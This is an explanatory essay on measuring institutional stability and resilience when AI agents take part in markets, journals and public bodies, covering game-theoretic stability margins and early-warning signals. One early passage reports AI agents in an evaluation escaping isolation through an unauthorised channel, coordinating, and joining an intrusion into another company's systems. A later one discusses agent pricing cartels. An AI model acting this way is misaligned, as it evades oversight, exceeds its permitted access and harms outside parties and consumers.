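# Indicators of institutional stability when AI agents take part in organisations and markets

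## Institutions, AI agents and indicators

An institution is a set of rules that organises how people deal with one another, together with the means of enforcing those rules. Share trading, peer review, employment and public procurement all depend on such rules. Economists, political scientists and students of organisations have developed many measurements that might show whether an institution is stable or resilient. A stable institution keeps its rules and functions through ordinary disturbances, while a resilient one can take a large shock and recover or adapt. Most of these measurements date from a time when the participants were people. AI agents, which are software that plans and acts over several steps with little human direction, now take part in firms, markets, journals and public bodies, and some of the old measurements may no longer mean what they did.

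### Rules and players

The economist Douglass North gave the usual definition of institutions in a 1990 book, where he called them "the rules of the game in a society". Some of these rules are formal, such as statutes, contracts and the listing requirements of an exchange. Others are norms and conventions that nobody enacted but most people follow. North describes organisations as the players. A company, a union or a university is a group of people who pursue a shared purpose under the rules and sometimes try to change the rules in their own favour.

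Everyday English uses "institution" for both organisations and the rules and expectations people rely on when dealing with each other. The company that runs a stock exchange is an organisation, with shareholders and a payroll. The institution consists of the rules for matching buyers with sellers, the trading halts, the settlement procedure and the expectation that the other side will deliver, all of which traders rely on when they send an order. The company can change owners without changing any of these. A scientific journal's publisher is an organisation, while its peer review is an institution that runs largely on an informal norm that people who submit papers should also referee them. A firm is harder to classify because it is a participant in the market but also a small institution internally, with employment contracts, spending limits, sign-off procedures and an unwritten understanding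 of whose objections count.

An organisation's health can be a poor indicator of the institution's health. For example, a publisher can report record profits in the same year that its referees give up on peer review.

Written rules can likewise drift away from the rules in use, meaning the ones participants follow, and an auditor who reads only the written rules can miss the difference. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives an example in which all the participants were AI agents. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and settled into shared conventions. Around 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face,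 a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation.

### Agents and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over several steps with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop of three steps. A large language model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools the surrounding software gives it, and observes the result, then repeats the loop. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops, as well as a fixed sequence of prompts, which cannot change course in response to results.

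The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Economists have long used the word for shareholders who hire managers and clients who hire lawyers. Their central worry is that no contract covers every situation, which leaves the manager or lawyer room to pursue something else. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that designers of AI systems have the same problem, because no reward specification covers every situation either. They write that AI agents may well be optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". When a contract has gaps, a human employee falls back on custom, law and the wish to keep the job. It is an open question how far AI agents have any equivalent, and Hadfield and Koh cite work that disputes whether language models have stable preferences at all.

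In Hadfield and Koh's analogy, the principal is the designer. Reid and colleagues use the term for the party that gives the agent its mandate, often the organisation that deploys it. Their definition is more useful for judging an institution, because the deploying organisation is the one that signed the contract, holds the trading licence or submitted the paper.

### What the old rules assume about people

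Many rules work only because of unstated facts about people, such as their slowness. A bank's escalation procedure relies on a problem on the trading desk staying roughly the same size until a manager has read the email. Reid and colleagues warn that among agents a failure can spread through a system faster than a human can step in, and that oversight at human pace becomes saturated. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral (2026). At a journal, the same problem appears as a queue of manuscripts waiting for referees. Törnberg notes that agents can produce scientific claims at scale with no matching rise in reliable scrutiny.

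An operator can also run ten thousand copies of one AI agent, which is impossible with a person. Votes, limits per customer and consultations that weigh the number of replies all depend on participants being scarce. Copying could also change organisations. Economists have explained the limited size of firms partly by the difficulty of passing on what people know and keeping them motivated. Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI, since a firm can duplicate an improvement across all its agents at once. If so, firms may grow larger and markets more concentrated, though Hadfield and Koh pose this as a research question and have no data on it yet.

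AI agents may also judge less independently than people do. Ten agents assessing a loan may all run on the same model, whereas ten human loan officers would bring experience from different careers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms reported using OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, so many firms use more than one supplier. Törnberg argues that in peer review, agreement among agents with a common model may be very weak evidence. Hadfield and Koh argue that when AI shoppers make mistakes, market prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A bias common to all the shoppers breaks the second condition. Sharing a supplier does not prove that firms make the same mistakes, so this has to be measured.

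Reputation depends on cheaters staying around under the same name, but an operator can easily retire an agent and start another. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent whose identity is so transient. Törnberg would therefore hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent, backed by records of what the agent did and which model it ran on. This depends heavily on somebody checking who the operators are.

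None of the four differences (speed, copying, shared models, easy changes of identity) is wholly new. Algorithms have long traded faster than people, and fraudsters have long used shell companies. But language models are general enough that the same combination can now appear in refereeing, claims handling or procurement, where institutions have had no time to adapt their rules. Reid and colleagues also think much ordinary practice still applies, such as giving each role the minimum permissions and ensuring that nobody can both initiate and approve a payment.

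Copying also has an advantage for measuring institutions. Researchers can put the same thousand agents through two different sets of rules and compare the results, which they can't do with human referees. Törnberg proposes a research programme of this kind. Hadfield and Koh agree that experiments on agents are cheap and easy to run at scale, but caution that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

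### Who governs the agents

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. In what they call singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims pipeline. That organisation can set permissions, inspect the whole system and shut it down. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace with terms of participation. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and their incentives may conflict. In open environments, nobody governs the whole. Agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and the sensible default is distrust. Any governance comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

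An organisation can move from one setting to another by changing where it deploys its agents, regardless of how capable they are. It can also move without noticing. For example, a company might build a service agent for human customers and treat the system as its own. If a customer then uses an agent to contact the company, perhaps one built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, the system contains an agent that the company does not govern, and the failures of the looser settings become possible.

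The setting also determines who holds the data needed for measurement. A single organisation can in principle log everything, although Reid and colleagues warn that even there the reasons for a decision may be scattered across several agents, with no single complete record. In a marketplace, members have to agree to share their logs. On the open internet, an observer can use only what is publicly visible.

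### Indicators and what they stand for

An indicator is a measurable quantity that serves as evidence about a property nobody can observe directly. Body temperature, for example, is an indicator of infection. A journal editor cannot directly observe whether unsound papers get caught, but can count retractions, the days until a first decision, or the share of referees who decline an invitation.

Any of these counts can change while the property it is meant to measure stays the same. Retractions may rise because refereeing got worse or because readers got better at finding errors. A journal may have no retractions because it is excellent or because nobody checks its papers.

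Retractions are also a lagging indicator, which means they change after the thing they are evidence of, often years after. A leading indicator changes beforehand. The share of referees who decline might be one, if overstretched referees turn down work before the quality of their reports drops. On an exchange, the number of trades cancelled as erroneous is a lagging indicator, while a fall in the volume of orders waiting to be filled might be a leading one. Calling something a leading indicator is an empirical claim about timing. It can only be tested against a record of past failures, which is short for institutions full of AI agents. The warning must also come early enough to leave time to respond. A monthly series can predict the slow decline of a journal, but it is too infrequent to warn of a failure that takes seconds.

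### How far agents take part today

Adoption figures for finance are also indicators, but people easily read too much into them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators, between October 2025 and January 2026. It reports "active adoption" of agentic AI at 52% of the firms, but this includes the 29% that were only piloting agents. The other 23% had reached the later stages, which the Centre calls scaling and transforming. Fintechs (mostly young, digital-first financial companies) were more likely than traditional institutions to be piloting agents (33% compared with 24%), but only slightly more likely to have deployed them (25% compared with 23%). Among regulators, active adoption was 28%, again including pilots.

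All of this is self-reported, and the Centre acknowledges that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. It also cites a survey by the chip maker Nvidia, which put the share of financial institutions with agents in production at 21%. Nvidia has an interest in the subject, but its figure is close to the Centre's.

Organisations can deploy an AI agent without giving it authority to act. For example, an agent that flags suspicious payments for a person to review counts as deployed. Reuters listed fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions as the current uses. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech on 1 October 2026, which the bank published as *Where AI risks meet* (2026), that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI in some form. In the same speech, The Brussels Times reported, she said that 5% of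 asset managers reported giving AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026), from the Portuguese outlet ECO, adds her remark that the 5% may rise.

The 5% figure probably comes from a survey by the consultancy Mercer, which gives the same figure in nearly the same words. Wealth Professional's *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 131 managers around the world responded in February and March 2026, and that 55% used AI in the investment process of at least one strategy. Five per cent of 131 is six or seven firms. Even these firms may not have let an AI trade alone, because the category includes recommendations as well as trades, and semi-autonomous as well as autonomous AI. Portfolio Adviser's *Mercer finds AI now used by majority of asset managers* reports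 that only 8% of firms saw measurable improvements in returns from AI, which may be one reason so few have gone further. The Cambridge and Mercer surveys covered different firms and used different questions, so dividing one figure by the other does not show that a tenth of adopters have handed over control.

The evidence is thinner outside finance. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. Most used them for internal work that a person or a program could check, or for narrow customer-facing tasks with strict guardrails. The main exception was coding, where one agent assigned sub-tasks to others. Consumers, who need no approval from a compliance department, were less cautious. In science, Törnberg points to Agents4Science and aiXiv, two initiatives in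 which agents serve as authors and referees, but does not estimate their share of the literature.

The finance surveys also count organisations, but the share of orders, loans or payments that no person looked at would be more informative. One very large asset manager among Mercer's six or seven could account for more such transactions than several hundred pilot projects.

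## What it means for an institution to be stable

A count of transactions that no person looked at measures how much of an institution's work agents now do, but not whether the institution would still function after a disruption. People use "stable", "robust" and "resilient" almost interchangeably when they discuss this, but they are different properties, and an institution can have one without the others.

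A stable institution keeps working through ordinary disturbances, such as a busy month or a change of staff. A resilient institution retains its function after a large shock, even if it stops for a while and comes back changed. An institution is robust if participants would go on following the rules across a wide range of conditions, including some that haven't occurred yet. An exchange that has run without interruption through ten quiet years is stable, but its record is little evidence of robustness or resilience, because neither has been tested.

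### Speed of return and size of shock

The distinction between recovering quickly and surviving a large shock comes from ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, argued that ecologists had inherited a way of thinking from physics and engineering that might not suit their field. An engineer who builds a device for one task under predictable conditions wants constant performance and tries to correct any departure from it immediately. In a forest or fishery that outside events keep disturbing, it matters more whether the relationships between species persist.

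Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still persist. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) later called speed of return "engineering resilience" and used "ecological resilience" for the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before different processes control it.

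A system's speed of recovery can differ from its ability to withstand a large shock, as a ball in a bowl shows. The slope near the bottom determines how fast the ball rolls back after a nudge, while the rim determines how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the edge. A bowl can have steep sides and a low rim. If the ball has nowhere else to settle, only speed matters, and Holling thought the whole disagreement between the two views of stability depended on whether a second resting place exists. Institutions often have one. For example, a market can sustain itself when everyone expects honest delivery, but also when everyone expects to be cheated.

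Holling's (1973) main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that kills balsam fir in eastern Canada. He reported six outbreaks since the early 1700s, with the insect extremely rare in between. Each outbreak destroyed most of the mature fir, which then grew back. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, so the outbreaks keep those trees in the forest. The forest is very unstable if judged by how much it fluctuates, but the same mix of species has persisted for centuries.

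In the 1950s and 1960s, insecticide kept the budworm down. Tree deaths, the obvious thing to count, fell, and pulp mills expanded. But the spraying also left partly protected fir standing over larger areas, and Holling judged that both the forest and the local economy had become more vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any before.

He concluded that reducing variability always reduces resilience to some extent, and looked for a counterexample in animals. Cold-blooded land animals survive internal temperatures across a range of about 40 degrees centigrade, while birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly, have a range of only about 20. This fits the rule, but birds and mammals have flourished anyway, using roughly ten times the metabolic energy. Animals can evidently survive with a narrow tolerance as long as they have the energy to maintain control. A payment system with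 round-the-clock supervision may be more like a mammal than a forest, in which case the main concern is that the supervision could fail.

Forests have no contracts or regulators, so the analogy needs support from institutions. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, offer some by retelling the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's comparison of Sweden and Italy, which each had one dominant party after the Second World War. The Swedish party relied on the success of its programmes and the Italian one on patronage. When the Swedish party eventually lost, it found new recruits and survived. The Italian party lost amid scandal and virtually collapsed, which reshaped the country's politics. Counting years in office while both parties were winning would have revealed little of this difference.

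Resilience is hard to measure for the same reason. *Ecological resilience* (2016), a summary from the US Geological Survey, notes that it is often clear when a system of people and nature has exceeded its resilience, but hard to predict when it will.

### The same rules with a different function

An institution can also lose its function without any shock. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, calls it drift when rules stay formally the same but their impact changes because outside conditions have shifted. In Japan, people moved to the cities, but the Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate seats in the Diet, the national parliament, so a rural vote came to weigh more than an urban one. Mahoney and Thelen count this as a change that politicians promoted, since their inaction altered the outcome.

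Drift differs from conversion, in which people actively put old rules to new uses. New leaders at the YMCA, for instance, turned its mainly religious mission into a broader community one. Mahoney and Thelen also describe displacement, where new rules replace old ones, and layering, where people add new rules to the existing ones. An auditor who compared this year's rule book with last year's would find displacement and layering but miss drift and conversion.

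AI agents make drift easy wherever rules rely on participants being scarce, as in a public consultation that gives weight to the number of replies. It would be conversion if officials kept such a consultation going mainly to justify decisions they had already made.

Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where powerful participants can veto changes to the rules and where those who apply the rules have wide discretion. If they're right, some of the institutions that look most secure because nobody can amend them are also among the most likely to stop serving their purpose. A definition of stability based only on whether an institution keeps its form would rate these institutions as highly stable.

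In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) criticised research on drift, conversion and layering for lacking clear empirical indicators to tell them apart, and proposed some. For the Diet, an obvious indicator to try is the ratio of voters per seat in the cities to voters per seat in the countryside. A rising ratio is evidence of drift if the seats exist to give citizens equal representation, but someone who thought they existed to protect rural areas would see it as success.

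### When following the rules is the best response

For Greif and Laitin, an institution is self-enforcing when participants follow its rules because doing so is each one's best response to what the others do. Drivers, for example, keep to the right because other drivers do, and anyone who switched alone would be worse off.

Greif and Laitin argue that an institution can change from within even when nobody gains by deviating from its rules, because it slowly alters the conditions it depends on, such as how rich its participants are or which group they feel loyal to. They call these conditions quasi-parameters. Participants can treat them as fixed from day to day, but the institution changes them over decades. An institution reinforces itself if its effects widen the range of conditions under which following the rules is the best response, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. Reinforcement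 makes an institution more robust even while everyone's behaviour stays the same.

Their main example compares two medieval Italian cities. From 1096, consuls from the leading clans governed Genoa, and the clans kept the peace because each feared the others' soldiers. Peace made Genoa richer, which made control of the city more worth fighting for. From 1154, the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened northern Italy, which gave the clans a reason to cooperate, and trade kept growing. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew the emperor's attention away. The outside threat returned to its level before 1154, when the institution had kept Genoa peaceful, but this time the clans went to war with each other.

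In 1194 the Genoese brought in a podestà, a hired outsider who governed for a year with his own troops and was paid at the end. That restored the balance for a while, but the clans kept arming and the arrangement eventually failed too. Venice instead shared offices and profits among all the important clans. To choose the Doge, its head of state, Venice drew a committee of thirty by lot and then went through nine more rounds of delegation and lots, with no more than one member of a family on any committee. Venetian clans had little to gain from private armies and weakened over time, which made the rules even more secure.

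Greif and Laitin chose their two cases knowing how each ended, and no one was measuring clan loyalty in 1160. *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* credits Greif's general framework with recognising how rules, beliefs and organisations affect each other, but finds that it loses some of the empirical clarity of North's definition. Still, Greif and Laitin's account explains how an institution can fail under a disturbance it has already survived, which simpler accounts do not.

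It also separates stability from how much people benefit. Greif and Laitin point out that public pensions may lead to more old people and fewer children, which lowers the scheme's expected payoff. Political support can rise anyway, because pensioners become a larger share of the voters. In that case, a survey of how well the scheme pays would wrongly indicate that it was becoming less stable.

People may also keep to old rules after a small change in conditions. Greif and Laitin give three reasons: people don't know about the change, have no attention to spare for it, or can't coordinate on an alternative. An operator who can update a thousand agents overnight faces much less of a coordination problem, so institutions with many agents may have less of this inertia to protect them.

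### The stability margin

A simple game lets us express the "range of conditions" as a number. In each round, two traders make a deal, and each can honour it or cheat. If both honour it, each gets R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T = 5 and the other gets less than 1, say 0. In a single round, a trader gets more by cheating whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* explains that, under certain conditions, repetition turns the dilemma into an assurance game, where the good outcome can be self-enforcing.

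Two more quantities describe the institution. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is lower when traders are impatient or when the relationship may soon end. The probability p is the chance that a trader who cheats is punished. Nobody cooperates with a punished trader again, so that trader gets P in every later round. A trader who cheats and escapes punishment takes a new identity, resumes cooperating and gets R in every later round, like any honest newcomer.

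A trader who always honours deals receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). A trader who cheats once receives

T + d·[p·P + (1−p)·R]/(1−d).

Honesty is a best response when the honest total is at least as large as the cheat's. Multiplying both sides by (1−d) gives

R ≥ (1−d)·T + d·[R − p·(R−P)],

and collecting terms gives

(1−d)(T−R) ≤ d·p·(R−P).

The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss afterwards, both on a per-round scale. A trader who plans to cheat again under every new identity faces the same condition, because each new identity starts from the same position.

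With these payoffs, T−R and R−P both equal 2 and cancel out, so honesty lasts only if p is at least (1−d)/d. If d reflects only the chance of a next round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1−d).

| Discount factor d | Expected rounds | Lowest p that sustains honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1/19 |

Below d = 0.5 even certain punishment isn't enough.

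The stability margin is the distance between present conditions and those under which participants would stop following the rules. Here it can be measured as the actual p minus the lowest p that deters cheating. Suppose one marketplace punishes half of all cheats and its traders have d = 0.9. Its margin is 0.50 − 0.11 = 0.39. Another punishes 70% of cheats, but its traders come and go, and d is 0.6. Its margin is 0.70 − 0.67 = 0.03. Neither marketplace has any cheating at the moment, but the second is far closer to failure despite its better enforcement record.

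The margin also depends on which condition changes. In the first marketplace, the temptation T could rise from 5 to 12 before honesty stopped being the better choice, but in the second it could rise only to 5.1. Genoa's problem looks like a rising T. If success added 1 to T every year and changed nothing else, the first marketplace would have perfect compliance for seven years and fail in the eighth.

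Disposable identities lower p, and short-lived agents may lower d. The size of these effects depends partly on what the institution counts as a new participant. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which each of 16 providers had its planning skill copied once. They ran it under three sets of rules, which treated each copy as a new independent supplier, as licensed capacity belonging to the original owner, or as a successor that inherited the original's commitments. The agents completed all 64 tasks identically in every run, but who owed the work and who received the money depended on the rules. A cheat escapes more easily where copies count as newcomers than where they inherit obligations, though the simulation didn't test this because no agent defaulted.

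The formula assumes equal traders, but *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* finds that the conditions for self-enforcement become stricter when traders differ in size. The formula also assumes that participants know the payoffs and maximise them. An agent built on a language model might honour a deal out of habits from its training when cheating would be profitable, or cheat when it wouldn't be. For such agents, it would be safer to find the threshold by experiment, lowering p step by step in a test marketplace until they stop cooperating.

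A positive margin means that honesty can last once it exists, but not that it will return after a collapse. When everyone cheats, cheating is self-enforcing too, because a lone honest trader gets 0 instead of 1. A wide stability margin therefore doesn't guarantee resilience to a shock that changes what traders expect of each other.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the pricing agents of several online sellers keep prices high for years, and any agent that undercuts the others soon sets off a price war. This is the same game, with the shared high price as the reward and the price war as the punishment. Posted prices are public, so rivals notice nearly every cut, and if prices change many times a day, the next round comes soon. With the payoffs above and d = 0.99, about a 1% chance of detection would be enough to sustain the cartel. The cartel is stable and robust, and it is also resilient if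 it restores its prices after a jump in costs.

The cartel's stability benefits the sellers at their customers' expense. It is evidence that the market has lost one of its functions, which is to let buyers profit from competition. A regulator should want the cartel's margin to shrink. It could make price cuts harder for rivals to see, which lowers p in the inequality, or reward the first member to confess, which raises T. Determining whether high prices come from collusion at all is a separate measurement problem.

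An approvals office that passes every application would have no backlog, quick decisions and few complaints from applicants. Nobody inside would have a reason to behave differently, so it may well be self-enforcing. Its approval rate is useless as an indicator, because it would stay at 100% even if the share of false applications rose from one in a hundred to one in three. Agents that fill in forms for almost nothing could cause such a rise, and the office would then drift, approving more false applications under the same procedures.

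*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how its investigators applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of people who didn't exist. The federal Marketplace, which people designed for human applicants, approved all four invented applicants for 2024. It asked some of them for documents, received none and covered them anyway. Of 20 invented applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies. Tests in 2014–2016 had given similar results, so the weakness has been stable for a decade. GAO cautions that results from so small a test cannot be generalised to all enrollees.

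Some of the leniency is deliberate. The Marketplace allows several enrolments on one Social Security number so that the number's real owner can still get insurance after an identity theft or a typing error. An eligible patient in that position has reason to want the practice to last, while a taxpayer helping to fund nearly $124 billion a year in subsidies may prefer stricter checks. Anyone who gave the office a single stability score would have to favour one of these interests, probably without stating which.

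The exchange is the opposite of the approvals office. It halts for an hour, then reopens and carries on. Its uptime figure gets worse, and by Holling's 1973 definition it is briefly less stable than a rival that keeps trading. But if the halt gives traders time to correct a faulty agent, the exchange shows resilience, and an operator who tries to eliminate halts to improve the figure might repeat the mistake of the budworm sprayers. Resilience also requires that buyers and sellers return in similar numbers and that the exchange can settle the trades from before the halt. Even then, one recovery shows only that the exchange can absorb a shock of that size.

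If a market stopped trading for an hour, most long-term savers would hardly notice, but a firm that had to sell during that hour to meet a debt could go bankrupt. A good indicator for the savers might be whether trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices had returned to normal by the next day. The firm needs to know the longest interruption it might face.

Stability is therefore undesirable in the cartel, desirable to some people in the approvals office, and less important than recovery for most users of the exchange. Data on persistence alone could not have shown these differences. Gurney and Morstatter define an institution as viable only "under a declared criterion", which somebody has to choose. Törnberg adds that experiments on agents can assess whether they keep to a given objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. Anyone reporting an indicator of stability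 needs to state which function it concerns and for whom. For the approvals office, that could mean reporting the share of eligible applicants who get coverage and the share of planted false applications that staff reject.

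## Slow recovery as a warning of collapse

The time an exchange takes to return to normal after a halt may indicate how close it came to never recovering. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a collapse, and ecologists and climate scientists have tried to use this slowing as a warning. It could be useful for institutions because anyone with a record of ordinary fluctuations could, in principle, detect the danger without understanding its cause. The mathematics holds up well, but results from real lakes, markets and beehives are mixed.

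### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change moves a system into a different state that sustains itself. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, gives the example of a shallow lake. Underwater plants keep the water clear and clear water helps the plants grow, so the lake can take in a lot of fertiliser run-off with little visible change. Past some level of run-off, the plants die back and the water turns murky, which stops new plants from growing. The run-off then has to fall far below that level before the water clears again.

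In the ball-and-bowl analogy, more run-off makes the bowl shallower and brings its rim closer. Near the tipping point the bottom is almost flat, so the ball rolls back slowly after a tiny nudge. Researchers call this slow recovery critical slowing down.

A 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer and colleagues, which forms a chapter of Dakos's thesis, shows the effect with a short equation. Suppose the state x changes at the rate g·(x−s)·(x−u), where g is positive and s is smaller than u. The rate is zero at s and at u. Between them it is negative, so x falls back towards s, but above u it is positive, so x keeps rising. This means s is the bottom of the bowl and u is the rim. A small deviation from s shrinks at the rate g·(u−s), so the speed of recovery is proportional to the distance to the rim and falls to zero with it. In more realistic models the relation isn't exactly proportional, but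 recovery still slows steadily as the rim gets closer.

This is why speed of recovery, which is fairly safe to measure, might stand in for the size of shock a system can survive, which is risky to test directly. The substitution only works near this sort of tipping point. In one example from *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), a warm state's recovery time roughly doubled between two settings while its distance from the boundary halved, as the equation predicts. The two need not change together elsewhere, and the paper argues that they are separate questions because a system can become more likely to leave its current state without recovering any more slowly.

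### Two signals from one equation

Institutions rarely receive one clean nudge at a time. Small disturbances arrive constantly, so an observer has to infer the speed of recovery from the pattern of fluctuations. Let x(t) be the deviation from normal at time t, such as the number of cases above the usual backlog. The standard model, which *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) applies to fisheries and other shared resources, is

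x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise.

Here *a* is the share of a deviation that remains one step later. The noise is a new random disturbance at each step, with mean zero and variance *v*. As the system approaches the tipping point, *a* approaches 1 and deviations fade more and more slowly.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each value and the next. New noise is unrelated to x(t), so the covariance of x(t+1) and x(t) is a times the variance of x(t). Dividing by the variance shows that the lag-1 autocorrelation equals a.

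For the variance, call it V, the equation gives a²V from the old deviation plus v from the new noise. If the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, V is the same at every step, so V = a²V + v, and

V = v/(1−a²).

| a | Steps for a deviation to halve | Variance, as a multiple of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.33 to 5.26 times the noise variance, roughly a fourfold increase. But quadrupling the noise variance v while a stays at 0.5 has almost the same effect, raising the variance to 5.33 times the original v. Someone who watched only the variance couldn't tell a system that was losing its ability to recover from one that was going through a month of larger shocks. The autocorrelation would distinguish them, because it would stay at 0.5 in the second case.

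Both signals need a lot of data at the right frequency. With 100 observations and a true a of 0.5, the estimate of a has a standard error of about 0.09, so a rise to 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that error rates for common indicators can be severe even under favourable assumptions. Frequency matters especially when agents act fast. If a is 0.9 from one second to the next, the correlation between readings a minute apart is 0.9 to the power of 60, or about 0.002, and if a is 0.95 the correlation is still only about 0.05. Readings taken once a minute would look like pure noise until the system was very close to collapse.

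### What the signals assume

Slow recovery can warn of collapse only if conditions drift slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes rate-induced tipping, in which the speed of a change, rather than its final size, causes the collapse. An operator who moves a thousand agents to a new model overnight may change an institution's conditions too quickly for the change to show up in a window of past data.

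The system also has to stay near its resting point, because the equation is an approximation for small deviations. Large disturbances can instead make a lake flicker, or switch back and forth between clear and murky. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012) distinguishes this from slow recovery. Flickering can also be a warning, but the formulas above don't describe it. Data from institutions also contain weekly cycles and long-term growth, which an analyst must remove before applying the formulas. Scheffer and colleagues caution that the results depend on the method used to remove them.

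Rising variance and autocorrelation are reliable signs of slower recovery only if the character of the disturbances stays the same. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), both can rise in a purely linear system, which has no tipping point, if the disturbances are correlated over time and their character changes. For example, applications to a public office might once have arrived independently but now come in bursts that last several days, because many agents respond to the same news. The backlog would swing more widely and stay high for longer even if the office cleared cases as well as ever, and checking the autocorrelation would not distinguish this from slower recovery.

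Finally, slower recovery precedes only some collapses. A single large shock or an unlucky run of ordinary noise can cause a collapse even when the system's underlying stability hasn't changed, and in those cases recovery doesn't slow beforehand. An outage at a model supplier that disabled half the agents in a market would be such a shock. Recovery can also slow before smooth, reversible changes, so even a correctly measured slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that a collapse is coming.

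The absence of slow recovery is poor evidence of safety, because an observer may be measuring the wrong thing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many dimensions, stable fluctuations in one direction can hide slowing in another. For example, a marketplace's prices might recover within seconds while its sellers take longer after each scandal to resume honest delivery.

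### Lakes, markets and beehives

Scheffer and colleagues cited controlled experiments with lasers and neurons that showed recovery slowing at tipping points, and an analysis of eight abrupt ancient climate shifts that found autocorrelation rose before each one. Because all eight records ended in a known shift, they are weak evidence about how often autocorrelation rises without a shift following.

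*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a better test, carried out on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose to push the lake slowly towards a transition they expected, and those conditions are close to what the theory requires.

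Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, tested the same indicators on financial crashes, using three American stock indices and two European ones. For the Dow Jones index, they took about four years of daily closing prices before each of the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, removed the long-term trend, and computed the indicators over a moving window of 500 days. Autocorrelation showed little or no trend before any of the crashes, but variance rose strongly before all four. The other indices also showed no slowing and mostly showed rising variance, with weaker statistical support in some cases.

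In the notation above, v rose and a did not change. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the crashes were probably noise-driven jumps, which can happen far from a tipping point. They reproduced the pattern in a simple model by keeping the bowl fixed and gradually strengthening the noise. When they made the noise large but constant, no consistent warning appeared. They can't say where the growing noise in real markets came from, but it may have come from traders reacting to each other.

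They then searched 115 years of Dow Jones data for very consistent rises in variance, and found 16. Five preceded the four major crashes, with at least one before each, four preceded smaller crises such as the Panic of 1907, and seven were false alarms. Lead times varied widely. The signal before the dot-com crash of March 2000 began in December 1995, while others came only a few months ahead.

Slow recovery may be hard to detect in prices. Scheffer and colleagues note that when traders discover a predictable pattern, they profit from it, which tends to remove the pattern. A market might therefore be recovering more slowly in some other respect while its prices remain just as unpredictable. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* reports a warning in how information spreads, which avoids relying on price fluctuations alone.

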